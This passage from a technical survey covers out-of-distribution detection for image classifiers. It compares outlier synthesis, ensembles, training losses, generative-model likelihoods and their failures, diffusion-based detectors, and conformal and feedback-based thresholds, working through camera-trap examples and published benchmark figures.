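A classifier may recognise a zebra by its stripes alone and learn nothing about its legs. Rotation prediction also requires some knowledge of shape and orientation. During training, the network receives each image rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and must predict the angle as well as the class. Researchers call such tasks self-supervised because nobody has to label the angles by hand.

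Synthetic outliers are another substitute for real ones. Generating whole images is difficult. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried outliers from a GAN, a type of image generator, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%, compared with 97.2% after they fine-tuned the same network on real outliers. Newer methods generate feature vectors instead, which have far fewer dimensions than images:

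- VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), a 2022 method by Du, Wang, Cai and Li, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples points from its low-density edges. Training then teaches the network to separate these points from real features by their energy.
- NPOS (non-parametric outlier synthesis), a 2023 method by Tao, Du, Zhu and Li, drops the Gaussian assumption. It finds training images whose features lie far from their nearest neighbours, samples points around them and keeps the most remote.

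Both methods cover the space around the known classes, but the sampled points may not correspond to any real image. Neither method can directly help with an OOD image that the network places in the middle of a known class.

In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested these methods as baselines for their own. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | 200 ImageNet classes |
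|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with the softmax score | 87.7% / 91.0% | 83.3% / 90.1% |
| Rotation prediction | 86.6% / 94.7% | 81.1% / 92.7% |
| VOS | 86.7% / 90.8% | 66.2% / 75.8% |
| NPOS | 87.3% / 91.8% | 79.3% / 94.4% |

Rotation prediction and NPOS helped with far-OOD images, but none of the three methods beat the softmax score on near-OOD images. The VOS result on ImageNet is weak evidence about the method, because the network trained with VOS classified only 49.7% of known images correctly, compared with 86.4% for the ordinary classifier.

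### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Their disagreement can serve as a score. Suppose five networks each give a photograph a 60% probability of zebra and 40% of impala. For another photograph, three networks give zebra a probability of 100% and two give impala 100%. The average is 60% to 40% in both cases, but the networks disagree only on the second photograph. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 for the first photograph and 0.97 bits for the second.

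Every network in an ensemble should be uncertain about an ambiguous photograph of a known animal, but the networks may make different guesses about an unfamiliar animal. This can fail if all the networks learn the same shortcut. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports that deep ensembles significantly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout on OOD examples in the original 2017 work on deep ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less computation and runs one network several times with random units switched off. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one network, both to train and to run.

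### A comparison of four training losses

Most papers on training methods set out to promote a new one. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared four established losses that were not designed for OOD detection:

- **Cross-entropy** raises the probability of the correct class.
- **Prototype loss** learns a point in feature space for each class. It computes class probabilities from the distances to these points and pulls each image towards its own.
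- **Triplet loss** compares an image with one from the same class and one from another class. It is zero only if the first is closer by a set margin.
- **Average precision (AP) loss** ranks images by their score for each class and penalises images of other classes that rank above the correct ones.

They trained a ResNet-18 with each loss on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 ImageNet classes, five times each. They chose settings such as the learning rate by classification accuracy on held-out known images, and used separate OOD validation images to choose between two scores when a loss worked with both. Each cell in the table below gives classification accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

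| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 200 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 / 88.2 / 91.0 | 77.1 / 80.9 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Prototype | 95.1 / 87.9 / 91.3 | 78.2 / 80.0 / 79.9 | 86.1 / 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Triplet | 93.6 / 88.9 / 92.3 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 80.5 | 68.1 / 74.4 / 84.7 |
| AP | 94.9 / 88.8 / 92.3 | 77.2 / 79.3 / 77.7 | 86.7 / 82.5 / 90.5 |

On CIFAR-10, triplet and AP loss detected OOD images slightly better than cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy was best for near-OOD images and tied with triplet loss for far-OOD images, where the standard deviation between runs was about one point. On ImageNet, cross-entropy performed best in both detection tests. Triplet loss did badly with many classes, and Genç and colleagues suspect this is because useful triplets become harder to form.

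The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the losses were tested with different scores. Triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, and the others used the largest softmax probability or the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The distance score probably explains triplet loss's good results on CIFAR-10. In the OpenOOD results that Denipitiyage and colleagues list, nearest-neighbour detection on ordinary cross-entropy networks reached 90.6% and 93.0% on the same tests. It also beat the triplet networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. I see no reason in these results to replace cross-entropy with any of the other three losses.

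### BootOOD

Like NCI, BootOOD relies on neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network with $C$ classes, the class averages all lie at the same distance $m$ from the overall centre and are spread as far apart as possible. A mixture of two of them, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, then lies at a distance $r$ from the centre, where

$$r^2 = m^2\left[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\frac{C}{C-1}\right]$$

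Wang and colleagues train the classifier until its features collapse, then mix the features of images from different classes to create synthetic outliers. With ten classes, an equal mixture of two lies only 67% as far from the centre as the class averages. A small additional output layer helps train the network to place these mixtures closer to the centre than known images, and a further penalty keeps the mixtures from lining up with any class. After training, the researchers discard the extra layer and apply an ordinary score.

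The near-OOD AUROC was 92.4% on CIFAR-10, 83.1% on CIFAR-100 and 84.2% on the 200 ImageNet classes. Classification accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 77.2% to 78.9%.

The detection results depend on using a different score for each dataset. The length of the feature vector gave the 92.4% on CIFAR-10, but the same score reached 43.1% on CIFAR-100, which is worse than chance. Wang and colleagues report choosing the scores using only known images, but it's unclear how those images could show which score detects OOD images best. With the softmax score on every dataset, BootOOD improved on an ordinary classifier by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on ImageNet.

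### RankOOD

RankOOD uses the order of all the logits, not just the largest. A classifier that recognises a zebra might usually rank buffalo second and impala third. Denipitiyage and colleagues find the typical order for each class from an ordinary classifier, then train a new one to reproduce it as well as predict the class. The additional loss is the negative logarithm of

$$P(\pi \mid \ell) = \prod_{i} \frac{e^{\ell_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j\ge i} e^{\ell_{\pi_j}}}$$

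where $\pi_i$ is the class that should come in position $i$. This amounts to choosing the first class by softmax, removing it, choosing the second from the rest, and so on. If a photograph has logits of 5 for zebra, 3 for buffalo and 1 for impala, the expected order has a probability of 76%. Swapping the last two logits reduces this to 10%, while the softmax probability of zebra is 87% either way. An unfamiliar animal that happens to look like a zebra may still get the rest of the order wrong.

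RankOOD missed an average of 44.8% of near-OOD images over the same three sets of known classes, compared with 52.6% for an ordinary classifier with the softmax score and 34.3% for Outlier Exposure. Its AUROC for far-OOD images was 89.7%, almost the same as the 89.5% of nearest-neighbour detection, which needs no retraining.

RankOOD also has its own score, which penalises logits that are out of order. Denipitiyage and colleagues applied standard scores to the retrained networks to see whether the gain came from RankOOD's score or from the training. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and house numbers as OOD, the softmax score missed 24.2% of the OOD images on an ordinary network and about 15.2% on a RankOOD network, while RankOOD's own score missed 12.2%. So the training accounts for about three quarters of the improvement.

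RankOOD networks trained for 500 epochs on CIFAR and 300 on ImageNet, whereas the OpenOOD defaults, which Genç and colleagues followed, are 100 and 90. If the ordinary networks used the defaults, some of RankOOD's gain may come from longer training and not from learning the order of the classes. RankOOD's own score also had an advantage, since its weights were fitted to validation data that included OOD images.

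### Costs of retraining

Computing time is the most obvious drawback. One epoch of RankOOD training on the 200 ImageNet classes took about 1,400 seconds of GPU time, so 300 epochs take about 117 hours. Fine-tuning takes much less time, but it still requires access to the weights and the training data, which a team using someone else's classifier may not have.

Retraining can also make the classifier less accurate. *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-Tuning* (2023) treats the trade-off between accuracy and detection as the central problem of fine-tuning on outliers. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 95.2% to 94.2%. BootOOD improved accuracy on CIFAR-100, so retraining doesn't always reduce it.

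Outlier data need careful filtering because they can include classes the classifier is meant to recognize. For example, if a camera-trap team downloads animal photographs from the web to use as outliers, some will show zebras, and Outlier Exposure would then train the classifier to be unsure about zebras. Removing those photographs requires either labels or a good detector.

### Separating the method from the training recipe

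A training experiment can isolate the effect of a loss if everything else stays the same, including the architecture, data, number of epochs and score. It also needs several runs, because networks trained from different random starting weights differ. Experiments that remove one part of a method at a time come close to isolating its effect. When Wang and colleagues removed BootOOD's training on distances from the centre, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell by 4.2%, while removing the penalty for lining up with a class lowered it by only 0.7%. Ray and Srivastava removed four auxiliary losses one by one and found no significant change in AUROC on CIFAR-10, but with three runs per version, they could easily have missed a small effect.

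Comparisons between methods are less reliable because each method is trained differently. For example, the classifier of Ray and Srivastava used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while its competitors were trained on CIFAR alone. Results can also vary widely for the same method. LogitNorm's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 92.3% in the RankOOD paper but 65.6% in the BootOOD paper, where the network classified only 59.6% of known images correctly, so its training had evidently failed. The BootOOD paper also claims to beat Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 83.1%, but the RankOOD paper lists Outlier Exposure at 88.3%.

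The training recipe may also explain a disagreement about giving outliers their own class. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with such a class were worse at detecting OOD images than those trained to give outliers equal probabilities across the classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues later trained both kinds in the same way, and the difference largely disappeared.

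## Experiments with generative models of the data

The other model-based approach uses no classifier. Researchers train a generative model on the known images to estimate their density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, then flag any image whose estimated density is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this method in 1994. The method needs no class labels, so a camera-trap team could apply it to photographs that nobody has sorted by species.

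An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, treats an image as a sequence of colour values $x_1, \dots, x_D$ and predicts each value from the ones before it. The likelihood of the image is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual values:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

A normalising flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible network $f$ to turn the image into a vector of the same size. Training pushes these vectors towards a standard Gaussian distribution with density $p_z$. The likelihood is then

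$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the last term, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Papers usually report $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, the number of bits per dimension. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

### House numbers that look more likely than photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Glow assigned higher density to the house numbers, which took 2.39 bits per dimension, than to the CIFAR-10 test images, which took 3.46. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A typical house number therefore had about $10^{990}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image.

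PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder failed in the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. The failure occurred in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

### Image complexity

Simple images tend to get high likelihoods whatever they show. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues took images of random noise and averaged larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the images became simpler. They also compressed images from a dozen datasets and compared the file sizes with the log-likelihoods. For models trained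 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was below −0.9, so file size alone would have detected OOD images about as well as the likelihood.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found similar patterns in other data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. On bacterial DNA, the likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C bases.

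Such details matter so much because the log-likelihood is a sum over dimensions. Neighbouring pixels in a smooth region are easy to predict. If smoothness saves one bit per colour value, it saves 3,072 bits per image, while recognising the shape of a horse might save a hundred.

Nalisnick and colleagues derived a related explanation for flows whose volume term is the same for every image. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average images, but SVHN's house numbers vary less around the average. Under a standard Gaussian, data with a standard deviation of 0.5 have an average log density 0.375 higher per dimension than data with a standard deviation of 1. House numbers would therefore get higher likelihoods for any setting of the flow's weights. The derivation relies on a crude approximation around a single point, but it correctly predicted that reducing the contrast of images would raise their likelihood.

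### Typical sets

The densest point of a distribution can be one that almost never occurs. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions,

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

which is highest at the centre. But $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the sum of $d$ squared values that average 1 each, so it averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. With 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times higher than at the average distance, but the region around it is so small that it holds almost no probability. The shell where the samples lie is called the typical set.

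Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers are like the centre of the Gaussian. This would explain why a CIFAR-10 model never generates one. Their test takes a batch of $M$ images and flags it if the average log-likelihood is unusual in either direction:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \epsilon$$

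Here $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, and $\epsilon$ comes from resampling batches of held-out known images. The test succeeded in several cases where plain likelihood failed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied greatly between types of model. The test also cannot detect OOD images whose likelihoods are similar to those of the training images.

Testing batches makes the test more sensitive, but it also makes it react to label shift. Suppose zebra photographs average 3.8 bits per dimension and those of other known species 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between photographs. If zebras fall from half of the photographs to a tenth, the average drops from 3.60 to 3.44. That drop is four standard errors for a batch of 100, so the test would flag the batch even if it contained no new species.

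### Errors that training cannot correct

A third explanation is that the models are wrong about images unlike their training data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, a highly atypical value for the data, as would happen if the data formed two narrow clusters at −1 and 1. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, whose no-free-lunch theorem appeared earlier, also blame estimation error. If CIFAR-10 and house numbers never overlap, the true density of a house number is zero, and any model that gives it a high density is wrong.

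*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) cautions that the failures of plain likelihood do not by themselves prove that a model fits badly. A rough calculation from the Glow results supports this. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model were perfect except that one in a thousand of its samples was a house number. This would add about 0.001 bits per photograph to a total of more than 10,000, so training would barely penalise it. House numbers take 2.06 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on them, and making them a thousand times rarer adds only 10 bits per image, so they would still take far fewer bits than photographs. For their density to fall below that of the photographs, the model would have to generate them less than once in $10^{1300}$ samples.

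No training procedure can control probabilities that small. Even the true density might fail to detect out-of-distribution images, because people selected the images in CIFAR-10, and they surely make mistakes more often than once in $10^{1300}$ images. The three explanations are compatible because simple images fill so little of the space that even a negligible probability, whether correct or mistaken, gives them a high density.

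### Why a perfect density can still fail

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more general argument. The same photograph can be stored in many ways without losing information, and whether it is an anomaly should not depend on that choice. But density does. If $z = f(x)$ for an invertible function $f$ of one variable, then

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

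Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where $f$ brings them closer together. Suppose the stored brightness $x$ of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. The table compares a bright pixel with a dark one in three representations.

| Representation | Density in general | Bright pixel ($x = 0.8$) | Dark pixel ($x = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $2x$ | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| $x^2$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
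| $x^4$ | $1/(2x^2)$ | 0.78 | 12.5 |

The pixels are the same in all three representations, but the dark pixel looks unusual in the first, the two are equal in the second, and the bright pixel looks unusual in the third. The second representation is plausible, since squaring roughly converts stored brightness into light intensity.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable representation of the data can produce practically any ranking of inputs by density. In two or more dimensions, an invertible map can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the whole distribution unchanged. Typicality tests on single inputs therefore also depend on the choice of representation.

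They also built an example with ordinary pixels. Most are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they have the same density as the black ones, because the black ones are spread over a thousand times as many shades. A perfect density model would flag only the grey. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.)

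The theorems allow contrived representations, so they don't predict how often density fails on ordinary images. They do show that detection by density depends on an assumption about the representation, and papers seldom state that assumption. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because $|f'(x)|$ cancels. If the second density in the pixel example is uniform in $x$, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4 in every row. Using a ratio agrees with the earlier result that the ideal score is a likelihood ratio, but someone still has to choose the second density.

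### Repairs based on ratios

Ren and colleagues train a second model of the same design on corrupted copies of the training data, in which they replace a random share of the values, usually 10–20%. The corruption destroys shapes but leaves general statistics such as the amount of black background. The score is

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

A large black area raises both terms about equally, so its effect cancels out. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using OOD data different from the final test sets.

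On DNA, the ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%, compared with 69.5% for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. This test is more realistic than most because the known classes were bacteria discovered before 2011 and the OOD classes were bacteria discovered after 2016.

Serrà and colleagues replace the second model with an ordinary image compressor. If the compressed file takes $L(x)$ bits per dimension, the score is

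$$S(x) = -\tfrac{1}{D}\log_2 p_{\text{in}}(x) - L(x)$$

Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits under the model and 2.0 when compressed, while a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.5 and 4.5. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives scores of 0.4 and −1.0, so the house number correctly scores higher. The compressor needs no training and no OOD images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) later applied a similar correction to diffusion models.

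Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, replace the generative models with a classifier trained to distinguish known images from a broad set of other images, with both kinds shown equally often. If the classifier gives an image a probability $c$ of being known, the ratio of the known density to the broad one is $c/(1-c)$. The broad set consists either of enlarged crops of the known images or of 300,000 small photographs from the web, with the known images mixed in. The researchers also add noise to all the images, which made the results more stable.

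The table gives the AUROC for three pairs of datasets, with the known images named first. The AUROCs for the plain likelihood come from Ren and colleagues for the first two pairs and from Serrà and colleagues for the third.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST, handwritten digits | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood, PixelCNN++ | 8.9% | 9.5% | 52.6% |
| Ratio to a background model, PixelCNN++ | 99.4% | 93.0% | – |
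| Complexity correction, PixelCNN++ | 96.7% | 92.9% | 53.5% |
| Complexity correction, Glow | 99.8% | 95.0% | 73.6% |
| Class ratio, crops | 73.1% | 98.0% | 54.7% |
| Class ratio, web photographs | 97.3% | 98.2% | 85.9% |

The repairs largely solve the well-known cases but help much less with near-OOD images. Even the 73.6% for Glow overstates detection performance, because Serrà and colleagues compared OOD images with the model's training images. Unseen CIFAR-10 images reached 61.8% in the same comparison, although they aren't OOD.

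The method with the best near-OOD result no longer models the data. It learns from outside photographs, much like Outlier Exposure. Its result is still slightly below the roughly 88% that ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach on near-OOD images with the softmax score. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it reached only 64.4%.

### Reconstruction error in diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. For detection, the usual method adds noise to a test image, uses the model to remove it, and takes the difference between the restored image and the original as the score. A model trained only on images of zebras, impala and buffalo should restore an image of an aardvark less accurately.

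In *DUO* (2026), Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic show why detecting OOD images by their denoising error can fail even with a perfect denoiser. On average, the error on OOD images minus the error on known images is the sum of two parts. The first is how much harder OOD images are to denoise than known images, even with a denoiser made for them. The second is the extra error from using a denoiser made for the known images instead. The second part is never negative, but the first can be negative and larger in magnitude, in which case OOD images have a lower average error than known ones.

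Reconstruction error has the same weakness as likelihood, in that simple OOD inputs can get better scores than known inputs. Suppose known inputs are numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise of variance 1 is added to them. The best denoiser halves the noisy value, and its average squared error is 0.5. On OOD inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the same denoiser has an average error of 0.3125. The best denoiser for these OOD inputs would have an error of 0.2. The OOD error is therefore 0.3 lower because the inputs are easier to denoise (0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3) and 0.1125 higher because the denoiser was made for other inputs (0.3125 − 0.2 = 0.1125).

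Javid and colleagues also measure how much the activations in a middle layer change when they make small random changes to the noisy image. Their detector, DUO, puts this sensitivity and the reconstruction error on a common scale and adds them. To choose the layer, they use rotated and flipped copies of known images as stand-ins for OOD images. Across 12 pairs of datasets, DUO's average AUROC was about 6 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier detector, and it ran more than 30 times faster.

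### Telling kinds of shift apart

An operator may want to discard a blurred photograph but keep one of a new species for retraining. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a single score cannot support this choice. They extend the no-free-lunch result by showing that, for practically any score, there are two different OOD distributions with exactly the same score distribution as the known images. The proof applies the earlier construction twice.

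The paper's method, DISC, instead records several statistics along the denoising path. At several noise levels, it compares the noisy image with the denoised one by pixel error, structural similarity, distance in a pretrained network's features, and differences in texture and frequency. It also measures how stable the model's internal representation is. The theorem's proof works for any list of statistics that different images can share, so it doesn't support this particular list, and the case for DISC rests on its experiments.

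Jaziri and colleagues perform ordinary detection by fitting an anomaly detector to the statistics of known images. They identify the kind of shift with a small network trained on labelled examples of each kind. The five kinds include horizontal flips, black patches and photographs of butterflies when the known data is CIFAR-10, and corrupted images and handwritten digits when it is ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: kind identified | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: kind identified |
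|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.6% | 37.6% | 50.2% | 20.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 49.6% | 64.0% | 19.0% |
| All the single-score detectors together | – | 70.8% | – | 33.7% |
| DISC | 82.6% | 71.3% | 74.0% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a combination of ordinary scores identified the kind of shift almost as well as DISC, so the gain there came from using many scores and not from diffusion. On ImageNet, the denoising statistics improved identification a lot. DISC takes more computation than a single classifier score because it denoises each image at several noise levels. Jaziri and colleagues did not study label shift.

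### Do generative detectors compete on ImageNet?

Generative detectors now work on ImageNet-sized data, but the evidence doesn't show that they match the best classifier-based scores at finding new classes. DISC beat the softmax score on an unusual test. Two of its five OOD sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, contain photographs selected because they fooled a classifier, which puts classifier-based scores at a disadvantage. ImageNet-A and the corrupted images also show known classes, which most detectors are supposed to accept.

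*Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) tested a generative model on the four OOD sets commonly used to test classifier scores, which would allow a fairer comparison with those scores. The model learns to assign each image a single energy value, which is low for likely images. This energy detected OOD images better than the denoising errors of three large pretrained generators. One of those generators had also learned from the same pretrained vision network as the energy model, so that network alone doesn't explain the difference. But denoising error is a weak baseline, and classifier scores such as SCALE already reach an average AUROC above 96% on far-OOD images for ImageNet. The OpenOOD benchmark could show which approach works better, but it doesn't include generative methods.

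Some recent work fits density models to features instead of pixels. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits diffusion models to the features of several pretrained encoders and uses whichever result gives the strongest evidence that an input is out-of-distribution. This reduces the influence of pixel-level detail, but Le Lan and Dinh's argument also applies to features.

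Generative detectors are most attractive where labels are scarce or the data aren't images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), statistics of the denoising path, computed without labels, beat every baseline at recognising protein families absent from training. For some other kinds of shift, features from a network trained with labels may still work better.

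## Setting the threshold, and simulations of label shift

Every score described so far needs a threshold, which is usually set at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out ID images. With 1,000 images, that is the 50th-highest score. The images are held out because a network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on training images would cause too many false alarms.

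The rule fixes the false alarm rate but not the missed detection rate. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) point out in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that detectors with thresholds set this way missed between 60% and 96% of OOD images in the OpenOOD benchmark.

### How many alarms are correct

If a share $\pi$ of inputs are OOD, and a detector has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of its alarms that are correct is

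$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the earlier example, 1% of the 10,000 photographs showed new species, and the detector raised 75 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 13% of its alarms were correct. If 10% of the photographs had shown new species, 62.5% of the alarms would have been correct.

A stricter threshold raises this share but misses more OOD images. In the earlier example with two Gaussians whose means are two standard deviations apart, the best AUROC was 92%. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a threshold high enough to make half of the alarms correct catches only 18% of the OOD inputs. With means four standard deviations apart and an AUROC of 99.8%, a threshold that meets the same requirement would catch 95%.

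AUROC is not enough to judge a detector here, because the detector has to find anomalies at very low false alarm rates. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they find when false alarms must be rare.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods turn any score into a p-value by comparing it with the scores of $n$ held-out ID images, the calibration set. The p-value of an image $x$ is

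$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If 29 of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as a new photograph, its p-value is 30/1,001, or 3.0%. Flagging every image with a p-value of at most 5% gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%, because a new ID image is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 scores. Its chance of being in the top 50, and so being flagged, is 50/1,001.

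In practice this is almost the same as the usual percentile rule, but it adds a guarantee that holds for any score and any sample size. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a score of random numbers satisfies it, though such a score detects only about 5% of OOD images.

The argument works only if the calibration images and the new ID image are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If half of the calibration images show zebras but only a tenth of new ID images do, the calibration and new images are not exchangeable, so label shift can break the guarantee.

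The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that a team with an "unlucky" set can get too many false alarms from then on. For continuous scores, the false alarm rate varies between calibration sets according to a Beta distribution. At a target of 5%, its standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points with 100 calibration images, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) split about 530,000 house-number images into 53 calibration sets and found that the spread of false alarm rates closely matched the predicted distribution.

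A stricter cut-off can protect against an unlucky calibration sample. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for one that keeps the false alarm rate below the target with a chosen probability. With 1,000 calibration images, a target of 5% and a probability of 90%, the detector should flag an image only if at most 40 calibration images score at least as high, whereas the ordinary rule allows 49. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 4.1%. Novello and colleagues made a similar correction to published AUROCs at 99% confidence, which lowered OpenOOD results by roughly one to two percentage points, often more than the difference between competing methods.

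### Controlling the share of false alarms

A team that processes its photographs in batches can also limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ images with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that with conformal p-values this keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$, again on average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of false alarms itself, not just its expected value.

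The procedure may find no anomalies, because with $n$ calibration images no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. Flagging 100 of 10,000 photographs at $\alpha$ = 10% therefore takes at least 999 calibration images. Hennhöfer and Preisach give an example with 1,000 calibration images and a batch of 1,000. With a perfect score, the procedure finds all the anomalies if the batch contains ten, but only 3% of them on average if it contains five, because it must flag at least ten images or none.

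Changes in proportions can undermine this control too. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) studied a version of the procedure that calibrates on a labelled mixture. In OOD terms, if known animals make up 20% of the calibration set but 80% of the photographs in use, a nominal false discovery rate of 10% can approach 40%. Calibrating on known animals alone removes the dependence on this proportion, but only if their scores keep the same distribution. Choi also built worst cases in which a tiny mismatch in that distribution drives the false discovery rate close to 100% in large batches. Label shift among the known species could cause such a mismatch.

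### Thresholds that learn from human feedback

When missed detections do more harm than false alarms, as in medical diagnosis, a team may prefer to cap the missed detection rate. This requires OOD examples, which the team can collect while the system is in use. In Vishwakarma and colleagues' system, an expert labels every flagged image and a random 20% of the accepted ones. Each accepted image found to be OOD counts five times in the estimate of the missed detection rate, because only about one in five accepted images is checked. After each input, the system picks the highest threshold at which this estimate plus a safety margin stays below 5%.

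At first the margin is so wide that no threshold qualifies, and experts have to label everything. In simulations, the length of this phase depended on how common OOD inputs were:

| Share of OOD inputs | Inputs before the system accepts any automatically |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 20% | 1,770 |

Each row works out to about 354 OOD inputs. If only 1% of photographs showed new species, experts would have to label about 35,000 photographs before the system saved them any work. These figures also rely on a margin whose constants Vishwakarma and colleagues tuned by simulation. With the constants from their theorem, which the proven guarantee requires, the system would need more than 8,000 OOD inputs.

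Label shift among the known classes doesn't affect this guarantee, because the missed detection rate depends only on OOD images. It can still increase false alarms and therefore the experts' workload. The guarantee fails when a different kind of OOD image starts to arrive. Estimating the rate from only recent OOD images shortens the period when too many are missed, but the smaller sample needs a wider margin.

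*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) updates the score as well as the threshold. It trains a small network on the frozen classifier's features, using the OOD images that experts have identified. On CIFAR-10, starting from the energy score, this eventually raised the share of accepted known images by more than 40% compared with updating the threshold alone, while missed detections stayed below 5%. The learned score is fitted to the OOD images already identified, so missed detections rose more at first when the OOD images changed. The proof covers a more cautious variant than the one tested.

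### How class proportions enter the false alarm rate

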